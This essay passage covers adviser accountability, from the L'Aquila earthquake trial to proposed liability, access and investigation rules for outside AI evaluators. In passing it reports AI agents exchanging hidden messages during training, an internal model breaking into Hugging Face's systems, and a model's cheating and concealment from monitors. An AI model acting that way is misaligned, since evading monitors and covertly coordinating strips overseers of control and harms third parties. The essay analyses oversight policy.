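Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, repeated the theory in an interview before the meeting. He said the scientific community kept assuring him that the situation was favourable because of the continuous discharge of energy. He replied "Absolutely" when a journalist asked whether everyone should have a nice glass of wine.

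The meeting lasted about an hour. Someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, who ran the national geophysics institute, INGV, said this was unlikely in the short term, "but the possibility cannot be totally excluded". The experts concluded that a series of small tremors was not a sure sign that a strong earthquake would follow. Jordan considers this conclusion correct but incomplete, because it left out how much the risk had risen.

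The experts may also have had a chance to reject the energy theory. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports a prosecutor's claim that Franco Barberi, a volcanologist on the commission, asked his colleagues what they thought of it and that nobody answered. Two of them later told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the theory. The official minutes don't mention it, but this proves little, because Boschi says nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

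Afterwards De Bernardinis, Barberi, the mayor and a regional official held a press conference. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, De Bernardinis and the mayor urged people to stay calm and said that the scientists thought no major earthquake was on the way. Boschi says he didn't know about the press conference until he was back in Rome, but Barberi was there and could have corrected them.

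Shortly before 11 pm on 5 April, a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, persuaded his frightened wife and daughter to stay indoors because he remembered hearing that each shock made a large earthquake less likely. At 3.32 am the building collapsed and killed them both.

### The charge and the scientists' reply

The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall, "I know they can't predict earthquakes." He argued that the law required the commission to assess the risk to the city, which depends on its buildings and population as well as the ground beneath them. Barberi himself had compiled a survey in 1999 that, according to the prosecution, listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Picuti said the experts had barely discussed such dangers and had given residents no advice. Boschi had complained in a 2009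 letter that the meeting had not "even minimally discussed" what action to take.

Vittorini, who led a victims' association, also denied wanting to put science on trial. In Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial-for Failing to Communicate Well?*, he says that everyone knew the earthquake couldn't be predicted, and that residents had wanted clearer information so they could make their own choices.

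More than 5,000 scientists nevertheless signed a letter describing the case as a prosecution for failure to predict the earthquake, a charge Picuti hadn't made. The defendants had better replies. Boschi challenged anyone to find a document in which he had told people not to worry, and pointed out that he had for years called the region Italy's most dangerous. Barberi's lawyer compared the case to recommending a flight because flying is safer than driving, and said the advice would still be right if the plane crashed.

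The comparison applies to what Boschi said in the meeting, since an unlikely event can happen without making the estimate wrong. It doesn't apply to what De Bernardinis said, because advising someone to fly is reasonable but telling them that nothing can go wrong is not, even if they land safely.

The two sides also disagreed about what an adviser's job is. Jordan wants scientists to describe the hazard and officials to decide what to do about it. Picuti thought the commission had to consider the buildings too. The commission's name gives him some support, because it refers to risk, which seismologists themselves define to include the fragility of buildings. But officials hardly needed seismologists to tell them that a medieval city had fragile houses. John Mutter, a seismologist who refused to sign the letter, thought the defendants shouldn't go to jail but deserved a fine or a reprimand,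 because they should have reminded people what to do in an earthquake.

Jordan thought the prosecution had no merit. He knew the science as well as anyone, but he chaired an international commission that Bertolaso had appointed, and in its report the commission thanked both Bertolaso and one of the defendants for their help. His opinion of the seismology is therefore more persuasive than his lenient view of the department.

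### Why only the official's conviction stood

| Date | Court | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Trial court, L'Aquila | Guilty, six years each | Guilty, six years |
| November 2014 | Appeal court, L'Aquila | Acquitted | Guilty, two years |
| November 2015 | Supreme Court, Rome | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The prosecution had asked for only four years for each expert (Cartlidge, 2012, *Earthquake Experts Convicted of Manslaughter*). The trial judge found the experts' assessment vague and ineffective, and thought their reassurance had kept people indoors. The appeal judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*).

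The higher courts separated the experts' assessment from the official's public statement. A legal commentary, *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), explains that both courts considered the experts' work substantially correct. At the final hearing, the state's prosecutor supported the acquittals. According to Blitz Quotidiano, she argued that the commission's message wasn't reassuring enough to overcome residents' alarm, but that De Bernardinis's interview was.

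The courts also had to decide whether his words had caused anyone's death. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation, meaning that one person's statement led another to act differently. Eos reports that the charge covered only 29 of the deaths. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, testified that he and his family had gone outside after the tremor on 30 March. On 5 April they discussed the officials' reassurances and stayed inside, and his wife and two daughters died.

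The change in the family's behaviour is fairly good evidence, because the same people reacted differently to two strong tremors less than a week apart. But Cora described his reasons after the disaster, and people may also have stayed indoors because they were tired of getting up or the second tremor was weaker. No court could be certain what each victim would otherwise have done.

Lucy Jones, a scientist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the 2014 judgment seemed "an appropriate criminal outcome". The judgment was right to distinguish De Bernardinis, whose claim of "no danger" was false on the day he made it, from Boschi, whose answer was accurate then and still is. METR also went beyond its evidence, though much less, when it wrote "a reassuring sign", but it published the phrase next to its own caveats. L'Aquila's experts published nothing that residents could have compared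 with the interview.

The distinction doesn't clear the experts of every fault. If they sat silently while Barberi asked about a theory they knew was wrong, they failed to do an easy part of their job. They would deserve criticism for that, but it falls far short of manslaughter.

De Bernardinis's punishment still depended heavily on luck. If he had given the same interview during 1,000 similar swarms, roughly 999 would have faded without a disaster in the next three days, and residents might have remembered him as a calming influence. He was also a hydraulic engineer, and his lawyer said he had only repeated what scientists told him. Bertolaso, who had planned the reassurance, stood trial separately. In 2016 a judge acquitted him, AGI (2016) reported, although he had inspired the meeting, so, oddly, only De Bernardinis, who delivered the message, ended up with a conviction.

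Officials could also get into trouble for raising the alarm. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, evacuated several villages in north-west Tuscany during an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake came, and he faced an investigation for causing panic. Officials who know both cases could reasonably conclude that the authorities would judge them by whether a major earthquake followed.

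### Whether experts stopped giving advice

The day after the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani, then head of the Major Risks Commission, resigned in protest with other senior members. Their resignations are the clearest sign of unwillingness to serve. They show that the verdict angered the commission's leaders, but not that Italy ran short of advisers or that later advice was worse.

Most other claims about a chilling effect are predictions or impressions. The statistician David Spiegelhalter said that the "bizarre verdict will chill anyone who gives scientific advice" (quoted in Corneliussen, *News organizations widely report scientists' dismay over Italian trial result*). Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues write in *The l'Aquila trial* that the verdict had a "tremendous impact" on how scientists give their opinions. They are well placed to know, but they were defending the accused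 scientists. Boschi's evidence is more direct. Before the trial began, he told Hall that he no longer answered journalists' questions and that "Scientists have to shut up." But he was a defendant, and most lawyers would have advised him to keep quiet anyway.

Someone could test whether experts became less willing to advise by counting how many declined a seat on the commission before and after 2012, or by comparing INGV's public statements about similar earthquake swarms in the two periods. The resignations and quotations are not enough to answer the question.

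Later warnings raise a similar problem. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, in north-west Tuscany, authorities warned of further shocks and many people spent a night outdoors. No large earthquake followed, and critics blamed fear of prosecution. They may be right, but Zamberletti had ordered his evacuation in the same part of Italy 24 years before L'Aquila. After 2009, officials also had an honest reason to take swarms more seriously. Fear and learning can lead to the same decision, as with the auditors who declined to certify Brazilian dams.

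Amato and colleagues raise the more theoretical worry that the Supreme Court's loose standard of foreseeability could make officials extremely cautious. An official could reasonably worry about this, but the commentary doesn't show that anyone changed their behaviour.

### Publishing the odds

The recommendations for communicating forecasts are much better documented, but the prosecution didn't cause them. Italy created Jordan's international commission within weeks of the earthquake, and the commission released its main recommendations in October 2009, before prosecutors announced the charges in June 2010.

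Jordan and colleagues recommended publishing earthquake probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during a swarm, so that people would know which figures were normal. They also wanted governments to decide in advance which probability would trigger which response. Officials would then have a rule to follow during a crisis, and nobody could fairly call a warning reckless just because no earthquake came. When they finished their report, none of the six countries they surveyed had such a system fully in place nationally. Cartlidge reports that New Zealand's scientists did keep the public informed of changing probabilities after the earthquakes near Christchurch in 2010 and 2011.

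Residents of L'Aquila might not have known what to do with odds of 1 in 1,000. Mutter thought people mainly wanted clear advice. The authorities could have explained the risk and given advice by saying that a large earthquake was unlikely but much more likely than usual, and that anyone in an old building might want to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

Publishing probabilities, rather than saying only that there is "no danger", also lets forecasters build up a record, so they can be judged on more than one event. California has issued about ten alerts at the 1–5% level in nearly 20 years. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, there was a 60% to 90% chance that no major earthquake would follow any of the alerts. Ten alerts with no major earthquake would therefore be weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. Jordan and colleagues recommended testing forecasts continuously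 against what happens, including the small and moderate earthquakes that occur much more often.

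## Proposed rules for AI evaluators: access, liability and investigation

Few laws define what an outside AI reviewer has to do, so after an incident a court would look mainly at the reviewer's contract with the developer and at ordinary negligence law. These contracts became more generous in late 2026. Lawmakers have begun proposing rules, but most of the proposals concern developers and leave the reviewer's position unclear.

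### What the new contracts allow

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it called "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that it wants outsiders to read this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can, however, require redactions.

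Three weeks later, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR stated its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether METR chose the right one. In its pilot study of four developers earlier that year, METR had reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

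When a committee of British MPs asked about the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give them the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If these findings turn out to be badly wrong, METR won't be able to show the public why they had seemed reasonable.

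OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

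| Reviewer | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
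| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask these reviewers to delay publication or remove confidential information. Apollo says the removed information can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no payment, though OpenAI approves its staff and supplies the computing power. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

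OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

### How access changes what a reviewer answers for

Apollo had argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Apollo was seeking deeper access for itself, so it had an interest in making this argument. But OpenAI's timeline supports the argument, since the agents' messages began during training, weeks before METR's assessment. Nobody showed METR the records containing those messages,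 so it could not have noticed them.

A reviewer inside the company would have less excuse for missing a problem, but only in the things it could examine. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run, so it will be accountable for what it chooses to look for there, but not for a smaller run outside the agreement. The word "embedded" is too broad to establish what a reviewer could examine, because it could describe both Transluce's six weeks with selected material and the METR team's access at Anthropic.

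The ban on publishing results about internal models could be particularly unfair to Transluce. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model this winter, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. If that model later escaped, outsiders would see no warning in the published report and might conclude that Transluce had missed the problem. The unredacted copy would show that it hadn't, but only if someone independent could read that copy.

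Apollo's rule about staff conversations has a more mixed effect. If OpenAI formally confirms something false, OpenAI is at fault, not Apollo. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But companies often first learn of trouble from an employee's informal remark, such as the testers' comment that the GPT-4o update felt "off", and Apollo might hear such a remark and be unable to publish it.

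Reviewers can protect themselves by recording inadequate access before anything goes wrong. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo complained within three weeks of its announcement, so nobody could later dismiss the complaint as an excuse for missing a problem. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

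A reviewer may hesitate to use their access fully if the company can take it away. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power and model access it needed had at most partial independence. The finding comes from small projects, not from teams inside OpenAI, but Transluce has the same kind of dependence on OpenAI's computers.

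METR avoided some of these problems in its early years by disclaiming the role of auditor, which a team with six people inside Anthropic can't do. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR should not be regarded as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to outsiders.

### The main proposals

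The most detailed plan is the framework for auditing AI companies that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. It grades audits from AI Assurance Level 1 to 4 by how much the auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information and assess the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 as a baseline and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

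Putting the grade on the report's cover would help anyone judging the auditor later. Missing a dangerous model that the developer hid would contradict a level 4 auditor's main claim, but a level 1 auditor never claims it can detect such a lie. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, so an auditor would not have to answer for a model that the company changed a week after the audit.

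The framework proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It also proposes legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice. Both measures rightly depend on the auditor's conduct. But an oversight body that investigates only after a scandal will mostly review audits of releases that went badly. It would be fairer if it also inspected audits of uneventful releases, as the PCAOB does with financial audits.

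In the US Congress, the main proposals concern the developer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two of them. One, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Existing law would give the government's evaluators considerable protection, because people generally can't sue federal employees personally for negligence at work, and the government itself is immune from suits over many judgement calls. Private reviewers would not have that protection, and a developer facing a large claim would have a new reason to argue that an outside tester should have found the fault.

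Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create a federal regulator and a system of evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a reviewer accused of negligence would find it harder to prove that its work was good enough. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws, so much would probably still depend on how state courts apply negligence law.

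The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, including no legal powers to obtain access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports, and weak liability rules and whistleblower protection. The committee also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

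These ideas would help reviewers indirectly. An institute with a legal right to test models would not need to stay on good terms with developers, though it could also no longer use a company's refusal of access as an excuse. Whistleblower protection would help a reviewer on the developer's staff, but it would help an outside tester only if the law covered contractors and volunteers. None of the committee's ten gaps covers what happens to a reviewer who misses something.

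### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test models without a developer's invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a rule that shields people who meet certain conditions. The best-known version, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts.

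American law only partly protects such testers. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research, provided the researcher took care to avoid harming anyone. This policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI models for bias and other harms from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought their difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms of use.

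None of this would have protected Irregular or the UK AI Security Institute from claims by the people their tests affected in July 2026. A developer can let a tester attack its model, but it can't permit that model to attack somebody else's website. Brundage and colleagues say that a safe harbour should avoid a "liability gap", which here would mean a victim with nobody to sue. A good rule would stop developers from punishing a tester for finding or publishing a flaw, but let outsiders claim compensation from a tester who carelessly left the internet connection open.

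Reviewers can also harm a developer by leaking its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies have some reason to insist on security checks, and a safe harbour shouldn't excuse a reviewer who handles confidential material carelessly.

### Ultramares: the accountants and the lender

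The best-known American precedent on what a reviewer owes to people other than its client is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth slightly more than $1 million. The importer was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 in fake customer debts. Touche had supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern & Co. would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern & Co. money after seeing a copy, and Stern & Co. went bankrupt in January 1925.

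A jury found the accountants negligent and awarded Ultramares about $187,000. The higher court overturned the verdict because Touche owed a duty of care to its client, but not to everyone who might read its certificate. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that under a broader duty, a careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

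However, the court ordered a new trial on the claim of fraud. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books, and had given its opinion that the balance sheet was a true picture of the company's finances. If the accountants had not checked the fact, or had no real basis for the opinion, a jury could find that they had claimed knowledge they didn't have. Severe carelessness could be evidence of this.

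The distinction suits AI reviewers. An honest reviewer who missed a flaw during two weeks of testing would not owe money to every company that later bought the model, but a reviewer who never tested the safeguards and still certified that they worked could face a claim.

Cardozo set his limit in a case about Ultramares's financial losses, but American courts are more willing to hold a reviewer responsible when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given them its seal of approval. She had no contract with the magazine. If a hospital patient died after an AI model malfunctioned, a court might treat a widely advertised safety certificate more like that seal than like the balance sheet Touche certified.

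Legislators can also change the rule. Two years after *Ultramares*, Congress made accountants liable to investors for false statements they had certified in documents for the sale of shares. Accountants could avoid liability by showing that they had investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the statements. This defence depends on how the accountants worked, so it leaves less room for outcome bias, although whoever judges it already knows that the investors lost money.

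### PIP: the certifier and the patients

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, surgeons had given PIP implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. A court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

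European law required an independent body to approve PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (a separate business from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam). TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or examined the business records.

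PIP was bankrupt, so many women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the certifier's duties had been. In February 2017 the European court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because it found no such evidence in her case.

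French courts disagreed with the German court and with one another. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered the company to pay €60 million to 20,000 other women, or €3,000 each. France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

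These courts all knew about the scandal, so outcome bias alone can't explain why they disagreed. They disagreed mainly about how much a certifier should have checked without a specific reason for suspicion. TÜV Rheinland had a fair argument that it had done what the rules required and that a determined fraudster had deceived it. But in ten years of announced visits it never looked at the purchasing records, so the visits could show only that PIP was able to present itself well. The European Union later made surprise visits compulsory, so a certifier that relied only on announced visits today would not have that defence.

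The European court's rule would work well for AI reviewers. They can't investigate everything, but a warning sign should oblige them to look further or to state plainly that they did not. Under this rule, the cheating and concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol would have obliged METR to test OpenAI's monitors or say that it had not. METR would not have been obliged to discover the agents' message board.

### Whether liability makes reviewers careful or drives them out

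People who favour liability argue that reviewers will work harder if mistakes cost them money. Opponents reply that good reviewers will quit, or will write reports too vague to sue over. A rough calculation shows that both can be right.

In the earlier invented example, incidents follow 2% of careful sign-offs and 6% of careless ones. Suppose careful work costs an extra $200,000 per review, an incident leads to a $50 million claim, and outcome bias leads a court to blame 40% of the careful reviewers whose models cause an incident, along with 90% of the careless ones. The table gives the expected liability for each review.

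| Rule | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer pays after every incident | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Reviewer pays only if careless, and courts never err | $0 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Reviewer pays only if careless, but courts are biased | $400,000 | $2,700,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Biased courts, with damages capped at $5 million | $40,000 | $270,000 | $230,000 |

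Under every rule, careful work saves more than the $200,000 it costs, so liability encourages care. But with biased courts and no cap, a careful reviewer still has to pay $400,000 per review because of mistakes by judges and juries. A large testing company might pass this on to its customers, but a nonprofit like Transluce, which takes no fee, might decline the work. The cap cuts the burden to a tenth and still leaves a small incentive to be careful.

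Once a claim is large enough to bankrupt a reviewer, making it larger frightens reviewers more without giving victims any more money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but not much more than the Toulon court awarded in a single judgment. Insurance could help, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

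Experience in other professions gives some support to both sides. Lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then one of the largest American accounting firms, in 1990, yet companies could still find auditors. In 1995, Congress limited liability in many securities cases, so that an accounting firm that had not knowingly broken the law would pay only for its own share of the blame. In Europe, the number of bodies that certify medical devices fell after the PIP scandal, but the authorities had also made it harder to qualify, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits. Stricter rules similarly complicate the case of the Brazilian dam auditors.

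The worry about empty reports is well founded. For decades, American audit reports were nearly identical, and readers learned little from them beyond whether the company had passed. In 2017 the PCAOB required auditors to describe the most difficult judgements in each audit, although critics warned that this would invite lawsuits. Regulators can therefore require some content, but auditors can still write cautious generalities.

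Rules could require AI reviewers to state which versions they tested, for how long, what access the company refused and which warning signs they did not pursue. This would be more useful than asking them to be candid. Omitting an item would be a fault whether or not anything went wrong, so a reviewer who fears a lawsuit would have a reason to write more.

If reviewers are liable for approving a dangerous model but face no penalty for holding back a safe one, they will raise too many alarms. Making them liable for false alarms as well would be worse, since a developer could then use a lawsuit to silence an unwelcome finding. To limit excessive caution, the rules should instead have someone else decide whether to release the model and require evidence for warnings as well as sign-offs.

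The strongest case is for holding evaluators liable only when they are at fault, with a modest cap and no extra penalty for the scale of the disaster. The cap should not apply to fraud. Most of the compensation should come from the developer, which chose to release the model, profits from it and usually has far more money.

### Independent investigation

Courts are slow and look for someone to hold responsible. An independent investigator could first find out what happened, but no standing body does this for AI. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents acted against people's intentions. It covered the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how to share the results. Even so, the investigation at OpenAI the next month covered only what the company had agreed to.

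METR is also too involved to be the usual investigator. Two of its staff investigated the Hugging Face break-in two months after METR published an assessment of one of the models. They did not set out to judge that assessment, and nothing suggests they shielded it. But if a future investigation has to determine whether METR missed something, METR can't credibly conduct it. The same small group of organisations now tests models, works inside the companies and examines their failures.

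The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, offers a better model. It can demand evidence, but it doesn't run airlines, certify aircraft or punish pilots. By law, people suing over a crash can't use its report as evidence, though they can gather the underlying facts in other ways. A similar body for AI would protect reviewers more than threaten them, because it could read the confidential file and tell the public whether the review had been competent. It could also criticise a careless reviewer without its report becoming the main evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation has a separate protected reporting scheme, which encourages people to volunteer their own mistakes.

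An AI investigator would need the power to obtain training records, transcripts and unredacted versions of earlier reviews. Otherwise a company could refuse its requests, as Anthropic refused the MPs. It would also need compulsory incident reporting, which the British committee called for. If companies could choose what to disclose, the investigator would spend its time on the developers that had been most open.

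Staffing an investigative body would be difficult because many of the people who understand these systems well enough have worked for the developers or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone moving between AI companies and audit work, and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors also include cooling-off periods. An investigator would need a rule at least as strict, even though it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.
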